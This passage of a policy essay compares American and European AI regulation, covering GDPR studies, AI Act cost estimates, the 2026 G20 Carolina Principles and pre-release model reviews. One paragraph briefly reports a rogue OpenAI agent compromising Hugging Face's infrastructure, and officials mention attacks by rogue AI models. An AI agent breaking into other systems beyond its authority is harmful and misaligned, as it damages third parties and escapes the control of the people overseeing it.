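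The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is a better test, and the evidence there favours Kratsios. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. However, the study mostly compares the store before and after the law, so other changes at the time could account for part of the fall. It also does not estimate the value of the privacy that users gained.

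In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. This comparison is much closer to a real A-B test than anything Kratsios offered. But it covers only the first months, when investors may simply have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. If some of the money moved to American start-ups, these figures also overstate Europe's own loss.

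For the AI Act there are only forecasts, and they vary with who made them:

| Estimate | Who paid | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission impact assessment, 2021 | The Commission, which also commissioned the supporting study | €6,000–7,000 to bring a typical €170,000 high-risk system into line, plus €3,000–7,500 for checks |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | Part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose funders include large American technology companies | €31 billion over five years; almost 20% less investment in AI |

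The Commission's figures add up to 5% to 9% of the system's price. They leave out the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the supporting study put at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that has none. That would burden a start-up with one product far more than the smaller sums. The Center for Data Innovation took the same study's worst case of 17% in extra costs and applied it to AI spending in general. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. They seem right to the extent that the Center's €31 billion estimate is best read as an upper limit. Both estimates predate the rules for general-purpose models.

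ITIF has since turned to the Act's costs for American companies. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment in AI and narrow the country's lead over China. She made this prediction less than two months after the enforcement powers over model providers took effect.

Other causes could explain much of the gap between the continents, and nobody has worked out how much is due to regulation. Sioli blamed a fragmented market, in which 27 countries still have different employment rules and separate capital markets, making it hard for a successful start-up to grow. Europe then had few large platforms to supply the cloud computing and data that AI needs. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, reported to the Commission in 2024 that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity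 as American ones, and that the EU raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States. Vance himself complained in Paris that European countries were driving reliable power off their grids. But Draghi also listed the AI Act among the "onerous" barriers to innovation, which partly supports Kratsios.

China also complicates the A-B test. It has had binding rules for generative AI services offered to the public since August 2023, and many providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have nevertheless built some of the best models that anyone can download. The rules may still have slowed them down, and the Chinese state supports its AI industry in ways that Europe doesn't. But China is still the rival that Kratsios has warned about since 2019, so binding rules alone don't keep a country from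 being a leader in AI.

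## The G20 meeting of September 2026 and the European reply

In 2026 the United States hosted the G20, a group of large economies that includes the EU and China, so Kratsios could make his case to European officials at a meeting he helped run. On 1 and 2 September, OSTP and the Commerce Department held an Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The ministers agreed on a statement covering six subjects, from innovation policy to supply chains, and on the non-binding Carolina Principles for emerging technologies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

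Kratsios led the first day of the meeting and spoke by video with Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the second day, with guests including the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* reported that Kratsios's office and the Commerce Department were competing for influence over AI policy, which the White House called "fake news". Commerce has more legal power because it controls technology exports and runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

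### "A first-of-its-kind policy problem"

Kratsios told the ministers that they "do not need to approach each innovation in isolation" and should not treat every new technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem". Gökkoyun (2026) reported for Turkey's Anadolu news agency, in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, that he wanted governments to derive general principles from the stages that all technologies go through.

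In 2020 and 2025 Kratsios had said that the uses of AI vary too much for a single law. In Chapel Hill he made a new argument, that AI is too similar to earlier technologies to need its own law. Both arguments support leaving AI to existing regulators, and the new one works well for many familiar harms. For example, a bank that rejects loan applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

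It works less well for harms with few precedents. Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters that, shortly before the meeting, a rogue OpenAI agent (a program that acts with little human supervision) had compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Most industry regulators have little experience of products that break into other companies' systems. Kratsios allowed for new rules on "novel considerations", so he and the Europeans could agree on the principle and still disagree about how much of AI is novel.

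He also asked Musk what foreign governments should and should not do. Musk recommended an environment "relatively free of regulation", in which new things are "default legal", and said that in the EU they are "generally default illegal", according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. That is wrong about the AI Act, which imposes no duties on most systems. Musk was talking about European regulation in general, and "default illegal" may describe other EU laws better. But it also describes how the American FDA, Kratsios's favourite example of a good regulator, treats many medical devices, which it reviews before anyone may sell them.

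### What Washington sought and what the ministers adopted

Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development, according to *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. Axios reported that the administration was still debating a proposal for a domestic AI body modelled on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the ministers that he opposed a new regulator.

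Kratsios's own proposal was milder. He said countries that signed up would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations" and would not have to harmonise their legal systems or standardise their regulators.

The ministers did not adopt the White House's aim of avoiding new AI regulators. Neither the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* nor the longer ministerial statement mentions creating or avoiding new regulators. Some press coverage reported otherwise, including TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The same article said the principles favoured rules on demonstrated harms over hypothetical risks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had urged the ministers to take that approach, but it is not in the text either. In their statement, the ministers supported "sector-specific, risk-based approaches".

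The ministers kept Kratsios's proposal but qualified it. Members "aim to" focus new regulation on novel considerations that existing law "cannot adequately address", and to apply existing sectoral rules "where appropriate". They should rely on existing law "where possible" and weigh the cost of delayed adoption "among other factors". The ministers also wrote that governments should apply all the principles flexibly, "recognizing each member's respective legal frameworks and unique national circumstances".

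These phrases let each government decide what is appropriate, possible or adequate. The ministers went further and asked members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in this field. An American official could cite that sentence to oppose a global AI regulator. But the EU could also cite it to resist pressure from Washington, which has used tariffs and other measures to push for looser European digital rules, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

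The text may still have some influence. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but national governments cite its language when they act at home. A company lobbying against a new AI law can now cite a sentence about "duplicating existing protections" that the EU itself accepted.

### Whether the AI Act conflicts with the principles

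Most of the clauses on regulation are in the third part of the principles. The table compares five of these clauses with the AI Act as amended in July 2026.

| Clause | What members aim to do | How the AI Act compares |
|---|---|---|
| III.1 | Apply existing sectoral rules "where appropriate" | Fits for aviation and machinery, where the Act works mainly through industry law; less so for uses such as hiring |
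| III.2 | Limit new rules to gaps and avoid duplication | Disputed: the Commission justified the Act by a gap, but some products face overlapping rules |
| III.3 | Keep rules clear, stable and predictable | Poor recent record: the EU postponed the high-risk rules days before they were to start |
| III.5 | Update rules that no longer suit the technology | Fits: the Digital Omnibus did this |
| III.6 | Consider the cost of delayed or forgone adoption | No conflict: the clause leaves the weight of this factor to each government |

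None of these clauses directly conflicts with the Act. The greatest tension is over duplication, such as when a medical device must meet both the device rules and the AI Act. In July, before the ministers met, EU legislators adopted changes through the Digital Omnibus to reduce such overlaps. Kratsios could fairly say that the EU is moving towards clause III.2, but the principles did not cause those changes.

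Clause III.2 helps the EU on general-purpose models. No sectoral regulator oversees the developers of these models, and the ministers accepted that new rules may fill such gaps. Because the Commission enforces the Act's duties on developers through its new AI Office, those duties would be hard to defend under the White House's original aim, but the adopted text makes them much easier to defend.

### The endorsements of the EU and China

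Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20's members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, so his description was loose. The principles list no signatories, and the ministers describe themselves only as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Virkkunen attended for the Commission, and officials from Germany, France and Italy also attended. The ministers could not have claimed a consensus if Virkkunen had objected.

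The Commission does not seem to have explained its support in public. Virkkunen came closest in an interview after the meeting, saying the EU was eager to boost innovation but that governments needed to prepare together for new threats, including attacks by rogue AI models. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries," she added, according to The Star. The simplest explanation is that the principles did not require the EU to change any law, and refusing would have meant another quarrel with Washington.

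Kratsios told reporters on the first afternoon that China had signed. Its science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, attended, and Kratsios called their bilateral meeting "great". China's signature fits poorly with his 2020 argument that Europe should choose light rules to keep authoritarian governments from shaping the technology. If China can endorse the same principles, support for them no longer separates democracies from authoritarian states. The ministers wrote that the principles uphold "members' commitments to fundamental freedoms", but added no commitment against using AI to track or imprison a country's own people.

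Kratsios's argument about competitiveness still stands. China's signature does not show that heavy regulation is harmless, and if China regulated lightly, democracies would have more reason to worry about falling behind. But China evidently saw no conflict between the principles and its own binding rules for generative AI. If Kratsios accepts that, it would be hard for him to argue that the AI Act goes against the principles.

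### Virkkunen's reply

Virkkunen answered the American criticism in Chapel Hill by denying that the two systems were far apart. "In Europe, we have regulation in advance," she told Axios, adding that similar protections in America often come through court cases (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She also pointed to hundreds of US state laws. She did not defend every European rule, and said the EU had to become "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses.

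Stan tested her claim against events of the previous few weeks. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, giving OpenAI four months to comply with stricter rules. On 1 September, the day Kratsios spoke, the Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers, mostly about safety and copyright. In America, Meta had agreed in an August settlement with 51 attorneys general to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day.

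The settlement shows that American courts can produce strict rules, but it is poor evidence about AI because it concerned social media. Virkkunen's comparison also leaves out that the attorneys general obtained protection for teenagers only after the platforms had been in use for years, and that the settlement binds one company. The Commission could question more than 30 providers at once without first showing that any of them had harmed anyone. But its questions had not yet changed any product, while Meta had agreed to specific limits.

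State laws support her better. American states enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), which is fewer than "hundreds" but covers only one year. Three of the states' laws apply to developers of the most advanced models:

| State | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| California | Developers must be transparent about safety |
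| New York | Developers must report incidents, and the state has an oversight office |
| Illinois (signed July 2026) | Developers must have an independent auditor check their safety practices |

These laws regulate in advance, so America is closer to Europe on the most advanced models than Virkkunen's remark about court cases suggests. In the week of the ministerial, California's legislature also sent the governor a bill that would make a new product "default illegal" through a four-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

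The GW Regulatory Studies Center argued that a draft federal bill of June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would be even more onerous than the AI Act. The bill would require an independent assessment, whereas European companies can often assess themselves. The comparison is not quite fair, because the bill covers the most advanced models, while self-assessment in Europe is for high-risk systems such as hiring software. The closer European equivalent is the duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Still, the bipartisan draft suggests that concern about such models is not confined to Europe.

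The similarity is much weaker for ordinary uses of AI. A law about the developers of advanced models does not help a job applicant rejected by a program. Virkkunen was describing American law as a whole, but the administration Kratsios works for is trying to remove some of the state protections she cited. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against overriding state AI laws, but in December Trump ordered federal agencies to pressure the states, including by withholding funds. The order led several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, to repeal or narrow legislation.

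### Reviewing models before release

On the first day, Hassabis asked the G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems. The ministers did not take up the proposal. They supported "real-world testing environments" in the principles, but mainly to help companies show that new products work and bring them to market.

The American government, however, already examines some models. Axios reported that it has a voluntary framework under which officials may get access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed his company's GPT-6 Astra model. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." OpenAI released the model on 3 September, the day after the ministerial meeting ended.

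In April 2025 Kratsios accused the Biden administration of leading with a "spirit of fear", according to *Trump's tech and science policy chief* (Mathews, 2025). His criticism did not reject testing itself, and at CSIS that July he supported government evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The reviews therefore don't contradict him outright, but they make it harder to present examining a model before release as a European or Democratic habit.

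Altman's "of course" also recalls the argument over the EU's code of practice, which Kratsios thought American companies had signed under threat. A developer may also not feel entirely free to refuse when its own government asks for early access to a model, particularly if that government can restrict its exports. In June 2026 the administration temporarily barred foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cutting off customers in closely allied European countries.

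The White House does not plan to publish the review framework, so companies and the public cannot check which models it covers or what officials look for. The ministers said in clause III.3 of the Carolina Principles that regulatory pathways should be "clear, stable, transparent, evidence-based, and predictable". The EU's code is complex, but it is public. Virkkunen said the EU was working on its own plan for testing models before release and discussing the matter with its G7 partners, including the United States.

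### From Chapel Hill to Miami

European leaders appeared as cautious about AI after endorsing the principles as they had been before. Two weeks later, von der Leyen called for "pacing" the most advanced models (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Brussels was also considering a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections.

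The White House chose another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, technology executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a pledge there to keep their AI in check. According to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026), the pledge has no legal force, while the EU can fine the same companies for breaking its rules. Kratsios disliked the European code because the AI Act backs it. The pledge has no such law behind it, so the government cannot fine a company that breaks its promise.

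As of early December 2026, the G20 leaders had not yet held their meeting in Miami, which was due that month. They could endorse the Carolina Principles there, which would give them more political weight but not make them binding.
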